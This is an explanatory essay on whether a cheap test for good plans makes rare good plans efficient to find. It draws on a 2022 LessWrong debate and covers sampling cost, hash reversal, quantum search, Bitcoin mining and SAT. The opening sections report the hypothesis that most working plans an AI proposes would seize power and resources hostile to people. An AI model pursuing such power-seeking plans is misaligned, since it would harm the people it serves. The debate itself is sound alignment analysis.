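# When a cheap test for good plans is enough to find rare good plans efficiently

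## The claim, the exchange it comes from, and what search costs

Generate-and-test is one of the oldest ways of solving problems by machine. A generator proposes candidate answers, and a verifier checks whether each finished candidate is good. The generator can be random guessing, a search program or a language model. The verifier can be a few lines of code or a person who thinks for an afternoon. The success probability, p, is the chance that a single proposal is good. When p is small, the simplest method is repeated sampling, which means drawing proposals independently until the verifier accepts one.

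Anyone with a sound verifier and enough patience will get a good answer this way. Whether the search is practical is less clear, and Jacob Steinhardt and Oliver Habryka argued about it in early 2022 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, thought that someone who can tell good plans from bad ones is most of the way to finding good ones. Habryka, who runs the forum, thought this was true of some problems but badly wrong for many others.

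### The exchange

The argument began as a side thread. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (20 January 2022), Raemon recounted a conversation with John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend). Wentworth imagined asking an AI system for a plan to cure cancer. He said that most possible plans fail, and that most of those that would succeed involve gathering power and resources in ways hostile to people. Raemon saw two problems with having a researcher read the plans and discard the hostile ones. She may be unable to tell which plans are hostile, and even if she can, she will have to read a great many to find a good one. Wentworth added that people picture asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable, when the space of plans is exponentially large.

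Steinhardt, who posts as jsteinhardt, disputed the second answer. He did not see why it matters whether 1% or .00000001% of plans are good. Given any method for telling good plans from bad, he wrote, "you can chain it with an optimizer", meaning a procedure that keeps adjusting its proposals to do better on the test. He measured the difficulty in bits of selection, log2(1/p), where p is the fraction of plans that are good. This is the number of times one must halve the pool of proposals to leave only the good ones. The two cases come to 7 bits and 33 bits, which he called "not a clear qualitative difference". He said he would be surprised if someone could reach 50 bits and then hit a fundamental obstacle.

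Habryka asked how, concretely, one would chain an optimiser with his way of evaluating a plan if that meant thinking about its consequences for ten hours. Steinhardt pointed to the existing practice of training a neural network to imitate the person's judgments, then using the network's scores for reinforcement learning, which trains a generator to make high-scoring outputs more probable. He thought the techniques of the day could easily supply 33 bits.

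Habryka was not persuaded. He objected that with good plans this rare, a person would spend about 100,000 years judging plans before approving one, and the network would have nothing to imitate until then. He also objected that Steinhardt treats the rare good plan as a lucky draw from noise, when a generator may produce bad plans for a structural reason, which may take a lot of work to remove. Finally, he thought the claim was far too strong as a general rule, since it seemed to imply quick solutions to problems such as reversing a hash function (recovering an input from its scrambled output) and to settle much of the P versus NP question.

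Steinhardt replied that a verifier can provide more than a pass or fail. Habryka's 100,000 years follow only if all the failures look alike. In practice, Steinhardt said, people can compare failures, and training moves the generator towards the better ones. People can also mark which part of a plan they object to, and a sophisticated enough system could predict which plans they would approve without having seen an approved example. On the structural reasons, he asked what "costly" meant. He suggested minimising F(x) + c·A(x), where F(x) is the system's original training loss and A(x) is a penalty for disapproval, and raising the weight c until approval influences the system enough. Habryka answered that he meant costly in computation.

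He also thought that comparisons were "changing the problem formulation quite a bit", which seems right. Steinhardt's opening comment asked only for a method of distinguishing good plans from bad. Requiring the method to rank the bad plans too is a much stronger demand, because it must then provide a graded signal, meaning feedback that shows which failures are closer to success. Habryka agreed that ranking would help, but he still doubted that anyone would extract 33 bits in a reasonable time at ten hours per evaluation.

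Habryka then stated the claim he thought he was opposing, that an efficient test, plus any way of occasionally getting a correct solution, lets you build an efficient solver that works all the time. Steinhardt said this was not his claim, objecting to both its emphasis on efficiency and its "for all". His own claim was that most problems "of the sort you would come across in ML" can be solved with some engineering work if someone can recognise good answers to them. He gave two reasons. First, non-convex optimisation, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters on an error surface with many separate valleys, generally works despite having no theoretical guarantee. Second, researchers have many techniques for handling sparse rewards, where success is rare, and keep improving them.

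The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it is unclear which problems it covers. If the problems "you would come across in ML" are those that machine-learning researchers chose because their methods might work on them, the claim is close to true by selection. Habryka made roughly this complaint. He did not think that the plan-finding problem in Raemon's post resembled usual machine-learning problems, and he named driving, novel-writing and hacking as tasks that were easy to judge but hard to do. He ended by saying that he was "pretty genuinely confused" about which kinds of problem Steinhardt's claim holds for, and neither of them specified this in the thread.

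In the original exchange, Raemon uses "oracle" for the machine that writes the plans, while Habryka uses it for the test that judges them. To avoid confusion, this report calls the machine the "generator" and the test the "verifier."

### What repeated sampling costs

Suppose that the draws are independent and the verifier never errs. Let E be the average number of proposals until the first good one. The first draw uses up one proposal whatever happens. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the searcher is back at the start with E proposals still to go on average. So

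E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

If one plan in a hundred is good, the search takes a hundred proposals on average.

Some searchers will be unlucky, so the average is not a safe budget. All of N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which makes the chance of at least one success 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on dividing computing effort between generating and checking, calls this quantity coverage. To hold the risk of ending with nothing to at most d, the searcher needs (1 − p)^N ≤ d. Taking logarithms gives

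N ≥ ln(1/d) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/d) / p,

because −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p when p is small. A searcher who stops after 1/p proposals ends with nothing 37% of the time. About 3/p proposals bring that risk down to 5%, and about 13.8/p bring it down to one in a million. Reliability is therefore fairly cheap. Cutting the risk of failure by a factor of 50,000, from 5% to one in a million, multiplies the bill by less than five. A success probability 50,000 times smaller multiplies it by 50,000.

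To turn proposals into money or time, let g be the cost of generating one proposal and v the cost of checking it. The average cost of a good answer is then

(g + v) / p.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares language models by what a correct answer costs. It uses the same kind of ratio, dividing the average price of an attempt by the success rate, so a model that never succeeds has an infinite cost. The framework also includes the cost of hiring a human expert. "Efficient" means little without an alternative to compare with, since ten billion dollars would be an absurd price for a working sorting program but a bargain for a cure for cancer.

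In the formula, a cheap verifier makes v small but doesn't change g or p. Even if checking is free, each answer still costs g/p. If a proposal costs a dollar and one in ten billion succeeds, that is ten billion dollars per answer. Lowering the cost further requires making proposals cheaper or good ones more common.

This arithmetic rests on three assumptions. The first is that p is above zero on the problem at hand, which is the assumption Habryka's worry about structural failure bears on. An average success rate over many problems can hide the ones where p is zero. Suppose two generators each solve 1% of a large set of problems on the first try. One has a 1% chance on every problem, so with 459 draws per problem it will solve 99% of them. The other always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, so more sampling can't raise its success rate above 1%. For this reason, *Sample,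 Mix, or Verify?* gives each task its own success probability.

The second assumption is that proposals are independent. A generator that keeps making the same mistake wastes draws. One that avoids repeating failed proposals gains a little, though only about a factor of two when a single candidate in a finite list is good. The third assumption is that the verifier makes no errors. If it recognises a good candidate only with probability τ, the average number of proposals rises to 1/(τp), which is tolerable unless τ is very small. Accepting bad candidates does more harm when good ones are rare, and the thread has a separate argument about a judge who sometimes accepts them.

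The value of p depends on both the generator and the problem. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tailcalled illustrated this with two ways of searching for a cancer cure. If each candidate is a chemical mixture to inject into patients, a mixture that seizes power would have to be enormously complicated, so ordinary medicines will greatly outnumber such mixtures among the candidates that work. If each candidate is a computer program to run on a server, even an honest cure has to acquire some way of reaching patients, and from there it is a much shorter step to seizing more power. So whether Wentworth is right that most working plans are hostile depends on how the generator distributes its proposals.

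### The thread's own numbers

A success probability of 1% corresponds to 6.6 bits of selection, which Steinhardt rounded to 7. His other figure, .00000001%, is 10^-10, or 33.2 bits. If each check takes ten hours, an average search at the lower probability takes 10^11 hours, or about 11 million years for one person working day and night.

Habryka's figure of 100,000 years assumes 10^8 samples, which is a hundred times too few. He read .00000001 as a plain fraction, but Steinhardt had written .00000001 *per cent*, which is 10^-10. A success probability of 10^-8 would also correspond to 26.6 bits, though both men kept using 33. The error doesn't affect the argument, because 100,000 years is already too long to wait for the first approved plan, and the correct wait is a hundred times longer. Hiring more judges shortens the wait without reducing the total labour, and even with a million judges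 working around the clock, one good plan would take 11 years to find.

How bad this is depends heavily on the ten-hour figure. The table gives the average time one verifier, working without pause, would take to find a first success if generating proposals took no time.

| Success probability | Bits of selection | Average number of proposals | At a microsecond a check | At a second a check | At ten hours a check |
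|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 | a ten-thousandth of a second | under 2 minutes | 6 weeks |
| 10^-8 | 26.6 | 100 million | under 2 minutes | 3 years | 114,000 years |
| 10^-10 | 33.2 | 10 billion | under 3 hours | 317 years | 11 million years |
| 2^-50 | 50 | 1.1 million billion | 36 years | 36 million years | 1.3 trillion years |

With a fast automatic test, a 33-bit search takes an afternoon. In the same thread, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it plausible that "a stupid amount of high-speed trial and error" could cure cancer. Habryka's evaluation, by contrast, takes ten hours, so his first objection counts against Steinhardt's original comment, which said "any method", but leaves open what happens when checking is fast. Habryka's other two objections, about structural failure and about problems like hash reversal, do not depend on slow checking.

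The table also shows where Steinhardt's comparison of 7 bits with 33 goes wrong if we read it as a claim about repeated sampling. Each further bit halves p, which doubles the expected number of samples. Going from 7 bits to 33 multiplies that number by about a hundred million, and going from 33 to his 50 multiplies it by more than a hundred thousand again.

He can hardly have meant repeated sampling, though. Later in the thread under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* he agreed that 33 bits was "way too optimistic" and put even odds on the true requirement being between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. Repeated sampling would take around 10^301 proposals to supply 1,000 bits, more than any computer will ever make. His view makes sense only if the optimiser gains bits one after another, using roughly the same amount of computation for each, so that 1,000 bits take about thirty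 times as much computation as 33.

A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits shows how much partial feedback can shorten a search. One code in 10^10 opens it, so a random guess has the same success probability as in Steinhardt's example. If the lock gives no sign until all ten digits are right, a thief can expect to try billions of codes. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, he can set the dials one at a time in at most a hundred tries. The code contains 33.2 bits of information in both cases. Opening the silent lock is a black-box search, in which the thief learns only whether the verifier accepts each candidate.

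The same contrast makes Habryka's doubt about ranking less serious. A very generous assumption is that every ten-hour comparison of two plans supplies a full bit of the selection the generator needs. At that rate, 33 bits would take about two weeks of continuous judging, 1,000 bits a little over a year, and 100,000 bits about 114 years, which a large team could feasibly divide up. Real comparisons will supply less, perhaps far less, since preferring one bad plan to another may not help the generator find good ones. But the judging could take many times longer than 114 years and still fall far short of 11 million, and the 100,000 bits at the top of Steinhardt's range are thousands of times the 33 bits that Habryka doubted anyone could extract.

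### What one check teaches

Information theory puts a number on how little a silent lock gives away. The information in a yes-or-no answer is its entropy, the average surprise of hearing it:

H(p) = p·log2(1/p) + (1 − p)·log2(1/(1 − p)).

When p is 1/2, one check yields one bit on average, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. When p is 1%, it yields 0.08 bits. When p is 10^-10, it yields about 3.5 billionths of a bit, because the answer is almost always "no", as expected. An acceptance would yield 33.2 bits, but only one check in ten billion results in one, on average.

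Multiplying the information per check by the average number of checks gives H(p)/p. When p is 10^-10, this is 34.7 bits, made up of the 33.2 bits of selection and a remainder of about 1.4 bits that hardly changes with p. The verifier therefore does provide the information the searcher needs, but almost all of it comes from the check that ends the search, so until then the searcher knows little more about where to look than at the start.

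This makes it hard to train a generator on the verifier's answers. Reinforcement learning has to make successful outputs more probable, but if each attempt succeeds with probability 10^-10, the first billion attempts will usually all fail. If the verifier answers only yes or no, training cannot properly start until repeated sampling has found a success to reward.

Reinforcement learning can provide a language model with far less information per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, the first stage of building the model, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining, about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and a few once pretraining is well under way. According to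 *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning often provides only one success-or-failure verdict at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. That verdict carries at most one bit, so a 100,000-token attempt provides at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token. Producing the attempts also takes more computing time, because a model writes new text much less efficiently than it processes existing text.

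These figures are upper limits on information, and a bit about whether a long argument is sound may be more useful than a bit about the next word in a news story. The 2026 essay's title also presupposes that reinforcement learning works on language models. The entropy formula suggests one reason it can. A model that already solves a problem half the time gets a full bit from each verdict, nearly 300 million times what it would get with a success rate of 10^-10. Reinforcement learning is weakest in the situation Steinhardt's first comment described, where good answers are extremely rare and the generator has no initial tendency to produce them.

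### Three claims that the thread runs together

"You can find good plans even if they're rare" can mean at least three things, and the two men were not always discussing the same one.

- Reliable given enough runs. Repeated sampling will produce a good answer with as high a probability as anyone likes.
- Cheap per answer. The search costs little each time someone needs an answer, so (g + v)/p is small.
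- Cheap after training. Someone pays once to improve the generator, and from then on answers cost little.

The first claim follows from arithmetic, as long as p is above zero, the draws are independent and the verifier is sound. Habryka conceded it outright, writing that a system that is right once in 100,000,000 cases becomes right almost always if you run it a billion times and can tell when it succeeds. The formula gives a probability of about one in 22,000 that a billion draws at that rate all fail. He objected that the answer then takes a billion times longer.

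Whether a search is practical depends on the problem. Forty bits of search can be practical when proposing and checking a candidate takes a nanosecond on ordinary hardware, but even seven bits can be too many when each check is a clinical trial. We can use the formula to settle any single case once we know g, v and p, but not to predict p for a new kind of problem.

The two men really disagreed about training. Habryka imagined a system that charges $1 per attempt and succeeds once in a billion, and he expected that in most such situations nobody would get the price of a right answer down to anything close to $1. Steinhardt expected that for most machine-learning problems somebody would. What matters here is the amortised cost, the cost per answer once the expense of training is spread over all the answers the generator later gives. If training costs T, the improved generator succeeds with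 probability q, and people want M answers from it, each answer costs

T/M + (g + v)/q.

In Habryka's example, an answer costs a billion dollars without training. If ten billion dollars of training raised the success probability to one half, each answer would cost $2 to produce. This would save nothing on ten answers, because each answer's share of the training cost would still be a billion dollars. Including training, each answer would cost about $1,000 if ten million were needed, and $3 if ten billion were needed. Training is worth the money when many people want answers to problems of the same kind, or when what the generator learns on one problem carries over to others. It helps much less when someone needs a single answer to a problem unlike any other.

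T also depends on p. At one success in a billion and $1 an attempt, the ten billion dollars in this example would buy about ten accepted proposals, which is very little to train on. To raise the success probability for less than that, the trainer needs information beyond the verifier's rare acceptances. That information could come from failures that differ in useful ways, from easier problems of the same kind, or from a generator that has already learned something relevant.

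## Reversing a hash function

Habryka's clearest counterexample is reversing a hash function. The check is exact and takes almost no computation, but a failed guess seems to provide no information that could improve the next one.

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short string that looks random. SHA-256, the most familiar one, always returns 256 bits. It pads the message, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and processes each block in 64 steps that rotate, add and combine the contents of eight 32-bit registers. Many websites store their users' passwords only as hashes, so a thief who copies the database still has to work out which inputs produced the hashes.

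To check whether a guess reverses a given hash, the searcher hashes the guess and compares the result with the target, which takes one evaluation of the hash function. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) reports 151 million evaluations a second on a ten-core processor for a version of SHA-256 reduced to 20 steps. The full function is slower, but a check still takes very little computation.

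### Why near misses don't help

Changing one bit of the input changes about half of the 256 output bits, in no visible pattern. So the hash of a guess that differs from the right input by one letter looks no closer to the target than the hash of any other wrong guess.

The searcher could still rank the failures by how many output bits match the target. A typical wrong guess matches 128 of them. If the output bits behave like coin flips, the best of 2^33 guesses will match about 178. The best score would rise steadily, but it wouldn't guide the search, because small variations on the best guess would match only about 128 bits. Steinhardt replied to Habryka that people can compare failures. This only helps if candidates similar to the better failures are better than average, and with a good hash function they are no better than any other guess.

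### The black-box lower bound

We can prove that no optimiser helps if its only information about which candidates are good is the verifier's yes or no. Suppose there are N candidates, numbered 1 to N, and exactly one of them, x*, is good and is equally likely to be any of them. The verifier is a function f with f(x*) = 1 and f(x) = 0 for every other x. The searcher picks a candidate, learns the value of f, uses that answer to pick another, and continues until the verifier accepts. We count only the checks, and the searcher may do any amount of computation between them.

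Take any strategy that makes no random choices. Until it succeeds, every answer it receives is "no". Its second pick can therefore depend only on the fact that the first one failed, its third only on the fact that the first two failed, and so on. This means the strategy amounts to a list of candidates fixed before the search begins. If the list has no repeats, x* is equally likely to be in any position on it, so the average number of checks is

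(1 + 2 + ... + N) / N = (N + 1)/2.

Checking a candidate more than once only delays the remaining candidates. A randomized strategy amounts to choosing at random among fixed lists of candidates to check. Every such list averages at least (N + 1)/2 checks, so the strategy does too.

How the list is produced makes no difference. An evolutionary algorithm, a neural network trained on the failures or an arbitrarily capable AI system would have only a record of failed guesses to work from, and that record is the same wherever x* is among the untried candidates. Cleverness therefore saves only the factor of two that comes from not repeating failed guesses. If M of the candidates are good instead of one, the best strategy takes an average of (N + 1)/(M + 1) guesses.

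For 33 bits, N is 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, and a search takes 4.3 billion checks on average. At the speed Wain measured, that takes less than half a minute. But each further bit doubles the average number of checks, whichever optimiser is used. Steinhardt's opening comment is therefore false as a universal statement if the good plans have to be found in a practical amount of time.

The proof assumes that the searcher knows nothing about which inputs are likely. A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, so a thief who has its hash needs half a million checks on average, however good the hash function is. People also choose predictable passwords, so a thief who tries the common ones first will often succeed in far fewer checks than the formula gives. This thief has a better generator, but the verifier is no more informative than before.

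### What a quantum computer changes

A quantum computer can search faster than the bound allows because it can run the verifier on all the candidates at once, in a superposition. Each candidate in the superposition has a number called its amplitude. Measuring the machine returns one candidate, with probability equal to the square of its amplitude. Each of the N amplitudes starts at 1/√N, so checking all the candidates at once and then measuring returns each one with probability 1/N, which is no better than guessing.

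Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, makes the good candidate's amplitude grow. Each round has two parts:

- The verifier flips the sign of the good candidate's amplitude, from 1/√N to −1/√N.
- The machine reflects every amplitude about the average of all of them. The average is still very close to 1/√N, so the good candidate's amplitude goes from −1/√N to about 3/√N, while the others hardly move.

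At first, each further round adds about 2/√N to the good candidate's amplitude. After k such rounds the amplitude is roughly 2k/√N, so the success probability is about 4k²/N, compared with k/N for k ordinary checks. With N = 2^33, a thousand ordinary checks have one chance in 8.6 million of finding the answer, and a thousand rounds of Grover's algorithm have about one in 2,100.

*Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 2008) gives the success probability after T rounds as sin²(Tφ + φ/2), where φ is about 2/√N. The probability gets very close to 1 when T is about (π/4)√N and then falls, so the machine has to stop at the right time. For N = 2^33, the formula gives about 73,000 checks instead of 4.3 billion.

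That saving is huge, but Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that any quantum method that treats the verifier as a black box needs at least on the order of √N checks. The proof compares the machine with an identical one whose verifier rejects everything. The states of the two machines can diverge only through the part of the superposition on the good candidate. Because that candidate's location is unknown, each check adds only about 2/√N to the difference on average. Measurement cannot reliably tell the machines apart until the difference is of order 1, which takes on the order of √N checks. Zalka sharpened the result by showing that Grover's algorithm gives the highest possible success probability for any number of checks up to about (π/4)√N.

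A square-root speed-up effectively halves the number of bits in the hash, so the number of rounds still grows exponentially with the hash's length. Reversing a 256-bit hash would take about 2.7 × 10^38 rounds, or about 8 × 10^21 years at a billion rounds a second. Zalka showed that S quantum computers searching together finish only √S times sooner, so a hundred of them give a tenfold speed-up, while a hundred ordinary computers would give a hundredfold one. The method also requires a verifier that a quantum computer can run on a superposition of plans, which rules out a person who thinks about each plan for ten hours.

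### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run this kind of search on a large scale. A miner collects recent transactions into a block and keeps changing a few spare bits in the block's header until the header's hash, read as a number, falls below a target. (Bitcoin applies SHA-256 twice, which counts as one hash here.) The winner receives new bitcoin, and everybody else can check the header with a single hash. Many headers would pass, so this is much easier than finding an input that gives one exact output, but nobody knows a substantially better way to find one than to keep trying.

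The protocol adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks so that a block arrives every ten minutes on average. It expresses the target as a "difficulty", where a difficulty of 1 takes about 2^32 hashes per block. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026. The expected number of hashes per block is therefore

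145.09 × 10^12 × 2^32 ≈ 6.2 × 10^23,

which is 79 bits of selection. The network has to compute about 10^21 hashes a second to keep to its schedule. Over the previous thirteen months the difficulty ranged from 124.93 trillion to a record 155.97 trillion, by the figures in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). A swing that makes or breaks mining companies is worth about a third of a bit.

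The electricity figures are less certain, because nobody meters the whole network and the University of Cambridge's index is a modelled best guess. Cryptoast's *Le minage de Bitcoin devient de plus en plus écologique* reports an estimate by Cambridge researchers of 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, up from 138 in June 2024. van Rooyen (2026), in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, still gave 138 in September 2026 and wrote that the figure had barely moved in years. At 144 blocks a day, the two figures come to about 2.6 and 3.6 million kilowatt-hours per block. Each hash uses something like 20 trillionths of a joule, so it would be hard to find a generator or a check that uses less energy, but each answer still takes millions of kilowatt-hours because p is so small.

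In the thread under Raemon's post, Steinhardt thought it unlikely that someone could generate 100 bits and then run into a fundamental obstacle, "as opposed to an engineering / cost obstacle". The Bitcoin network does 33 bits of search in 8 trillionths of a second and 50 bits in a microsecond. At the same speed, 100 bits would take 39 years and 128 bits would take ten billion years. Only the amount of computation changes between 100 and 128 bits, but because it doubles with every bit, Steinhardt's distinction between fundamental and cost obstacles stops mattering in practice.

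Quantum computers would not make this search efficient soon. If M of N candidates pass, Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√(N/M) rounds to find one (*Microstate Distinguishability, Quantum Complexity, and the Eigenstate Thermalization Hypothesis*, 2020). For one Bitcoin block, that is 620 billion rounds. To find a block in ten minutes, a single machine would have to complete a billion rounds every second, each with a full evaluation of the hash in superposition.

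### What nobody has proved

The lower bound applies to a searcher who sees only the verifier's answers, but the code of SHA-256 is public, so anyone can study its 64 steps and try to work backwards from the output. Bennett and colleagues give the same caveat about their own theorem, which rules out only black-box methods. Methods that use a problem's structure can be much faster than black-box search. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm, for example, uses the mathematical structure of factoring instead of testing candidate divisors one by one. It factors numbers in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

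Shortened versions of SHA-256 show how much a searcher can gain from reading the code. Building on work by the cryptanalyst Basra, Wain reversed a 19-step version in a median of 19.5 seconds on one processor core, after 18 seconds of preparing tables. Black-box search would take about 2^256 evaluations. The method sets two internal registers to all ones, so one mixing operation no longer depends on part of its input. Some of the unknowns then drop out of the later equations, and what remains can be solved in pieces. Wain's paper is a recent preprint by a single author, but it includes the messages the method found, so anyone can check them by hashing them.

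Progress on the easy versions has not carried over to the full 64-step function. Adding a twentieth step raised the work to 2^46.6 evaluations, or 191 hours on a ten-core machine, several hundred thousand times as much computing as 19 steps. The attacks Wain lists on more than 20 steps are all theoretical. The one on 24 steps would take 2^240 evaluations, and the one that gets furthest, to 47 steps, would take 2^255.6, about a quarter less work than guessing.

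Doing much of the work in advance is another way around the bound. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography Tricks Make a Hard Problem a Little Easier* recounts how the cryptographer Martin Hellman found in 1980 that a table of carefully chosen inputs and outputs lets one invert most functions slightly faster than by exhaustive search, and how Amos Fiat and Moni Naor extended this to all functions in 2000. Building the table can take a very long time, so the method is worthwhile only when someone has many outputs of the same function to invert. This is the amortisation described in the previous section, with a very large amount of computation up front and a modest reduction in the computation per answer.

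AI systems can now look for structural weaknesses too. Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* describes an attack that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview developed on a 13-round version of the cipher LEA. The attack recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack required about 2^86 units of work. On SHA-1, an older relative of SHA-256, the model made only limited, preliminary improvements. Steinhardt might call the LEA result engineering work, but it came from analysing the cipher, and a searcher who could only submit guesses could not have found it.

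The case for SHA-256 therefore rests on experience. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) says people trust it because it has withstood more than twenty years of intense scrutiny. Bitcoin also offers a standing reward for a faster method. A block pays 3.125 new bitcoin, worth about $187,000 at the late-November price, and anyone who could find blocks with far fewer hashes could take much of the roughly $27 million paid out each day. This is good evidence, but it can't rule out a method no one has thought of yet.

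Reversing a hash function is also an unusual kind of problem, because cryptographers design hash functions so that failed guesses reveal nothing, and they discard designs that leak information. If machine-learning successes are a biased sample, as Habryka complained, hash functions are just as biased in the other direction. Habryka's example is enough to refute a claim about all problems, but it is weak evidence of how often a problem that nobody designed to resist search, such as curing cancer, will resist it anyway.

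The more general question is whether any function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A function f is *one-way* if it meets two conditions. First, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x. Second, no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can reverse f with more than a negligible chance of success. This means that if x is a random string of n bits and the algorithm receives only f(x), its chance of finding any input with that output falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c once n is large enough. SHA-256 has a fixed output length, so the definition strictly applies only to an imagined family of similar functions with longer and longer outputs.

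No one has proved that one-way functions exist. Quanta Magazine describes a 2020 result by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that ties the question to the difficulty of one problem, finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. If that problem is hard for most strings, their work shows how to build a one-way function. If it is easy, every function that is easy to compute, including any hash function, is also easy to invert.

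A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be solved quickly. If P equalled NP, there would be a fast way to find out whether any input of a given length that begins with 0 has the target hash, because such an input is itself a quickly checkable proof that the answer is yes. The answer would give the first bit. Asking the same about the second bit, then the third, and so on would recover the whole input with one question per bit. Nobody knows whether P differing from NP would in turn imply that one-way functions exist. P could differ from NP because of rare, contrived cases while the instances that anyone can actually generate are easy, and then there would be no one-way functions.

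## Satisfying a logical formula: what P versus NP says about the claim

Habryka thought that a general way of turning a cheap test into an efficient solver would settle much of the P versus NP question. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem that shows why. It asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Here is a formula with three variables:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) and (not x or not z)

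Each bracket is a clause, and a solution must make every clause true. If x is true, the second clause requires z to be true and the fourth requires z to be false, so x must be false. The first clause then requires y to be true, and the third requires z to be false. This is the only solution among the eight possible assignments.

A computer checks an assignment by reading through the clauses once, which takes a fraction of a second even for a million clauses. Finding a solution can take far longer, because n variables have 2^n assignments, about 10^30 when n is 100. Nobody designed SAT to resist search, whereas cryptographers design hash functions to do so, and the searcher can read the whole test before starting.

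### The general form of a cheap check

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of those whose yes answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is yes.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is also NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. The translation turns the program that checks candidates into a formula. The program runs as a long series of simple operations on bits, and the bits of the unknown candidate become variables. A few clauses per operation ensure that its output follows from its inputs, and one more clause requires the final output to be "accept". The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some candidate passes the check. A year later Richard Karp showed that many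 familiar problems about routes, groups and map colouring are NP-complete too, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all of NP.

SAT is therefore the general form of the problem in the thread, as long as a computer can run the test. Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, argues that most of what people try to discover fits this form. Mathematicians can check a proof, engineers can test a design against its specification, and hardly anyone takes on a task without some way of recognising success. He concedes that scientists often have not written their criteria as a program, but he believes they usually could. That belief is much harder to defend for plans that only a person can judge.

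A planning problem may fall outside NP even when any proposed plan can be checked exactly and automatically. In classical planning, a branch of AI, the planner receives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with its preconditions and effects. Anyone can check a plan by working through it one step at a time, but the shortest plan may be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. A description of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs fits on a page, yet the shortest solution has 1.8 × 10^19 moves, which would take 585,000 years to check at a million moves a second. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains all of NP, and most theorists think it is larger. If the planner accepts only plans below some modest length,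 the problem is in NP, and a SAT solver can search for a plan.

### What the unrestricted claim would imply

We can apply to SAT the claim that Steinhardt disowned, that an efficient test and an occasionally successful generator always yield an efficient solver.

The generator flips a coin to set each of the n variables. If the formula has a solution, the coins produce one with probability at least 2^-n. The verifier checks whether the assignment satisfies every clause. The claim then implies that some polynomial-time solver finds a solution to any satisfiable formula with probability at least 1/2. We can decide whether a formula is satisfiable by running this solver and answering yes only if its assignment passes the verifier's check.

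This procedure never answers yes wrongly, and it misses a true yes at most half the time. Problems with such an algorithm make up the class RP, for randomised polynomial time. Running the algorithm twenty times brings the chance of missing a yes below one in a million. SAT would therefore be in RP, and because every problem in NP translates into SAT, all of NP would be too. RP also lies inside NP, because a series of coin flips that leads to a yes is a proof that can be checked by rerunning the algorithm with the same flips. The unrestricted claim therefore implies that NP = RP.

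Very few theorists believe that NP = RP. Most also expect that fast algorithms can do without randomness with only a modest slowdown, in which case NP = RP would imply P = NP. But nobody has proved that NP and RP differ, so the theorists' belief doesn't refute the claim the way a proof does for black-box search.

The argument depends on the success probability shrinking exponentially as the problem grows. If it shrank only as 1/n³, repeated sampling would take about a million proposals at 100 variables and eight million at 200, so it would already be an efficient solver. With a probability of 2^-n, going from 100 variables to 200 squares the number of proposals. The word "occasionally" covers both cases, but the unrestricted claim is controversial only when the probability shrinks exponentially.

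### Judging unfinished answers

So far the verifier has judged only finished assignments. Suppose instead that it could judge unfinished ones, by answering whether some way of filling in the remaining variables would satisfy the formula. With the formula above, a searcher could proceed like this:

- Can x = true be completed? No, so x is false.
- Can x = false, y = true be completed? Yes, so keep y true.
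- Can x = false, y = true, z = true be completed? No, so z is false.

Three questions are enough to find the solution, while a searcher who can only test complete assignments needs 4.5 checks on average and may need eight. With 100 variables and a single solution, 100 questions are enough, while testing complete assignments takes an average of 6 × 10^29 checks.

Theorists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it turns a method for deciding whether a solution exists into a method for finding one. Once x has a value, a smaller formula remains, and deciding whether the unfinished assignment can be completed means solving SAT for that formula. A fast test of finished assignments therefore doesn't provide a fast test of unfinished ones unless SAT is easy.

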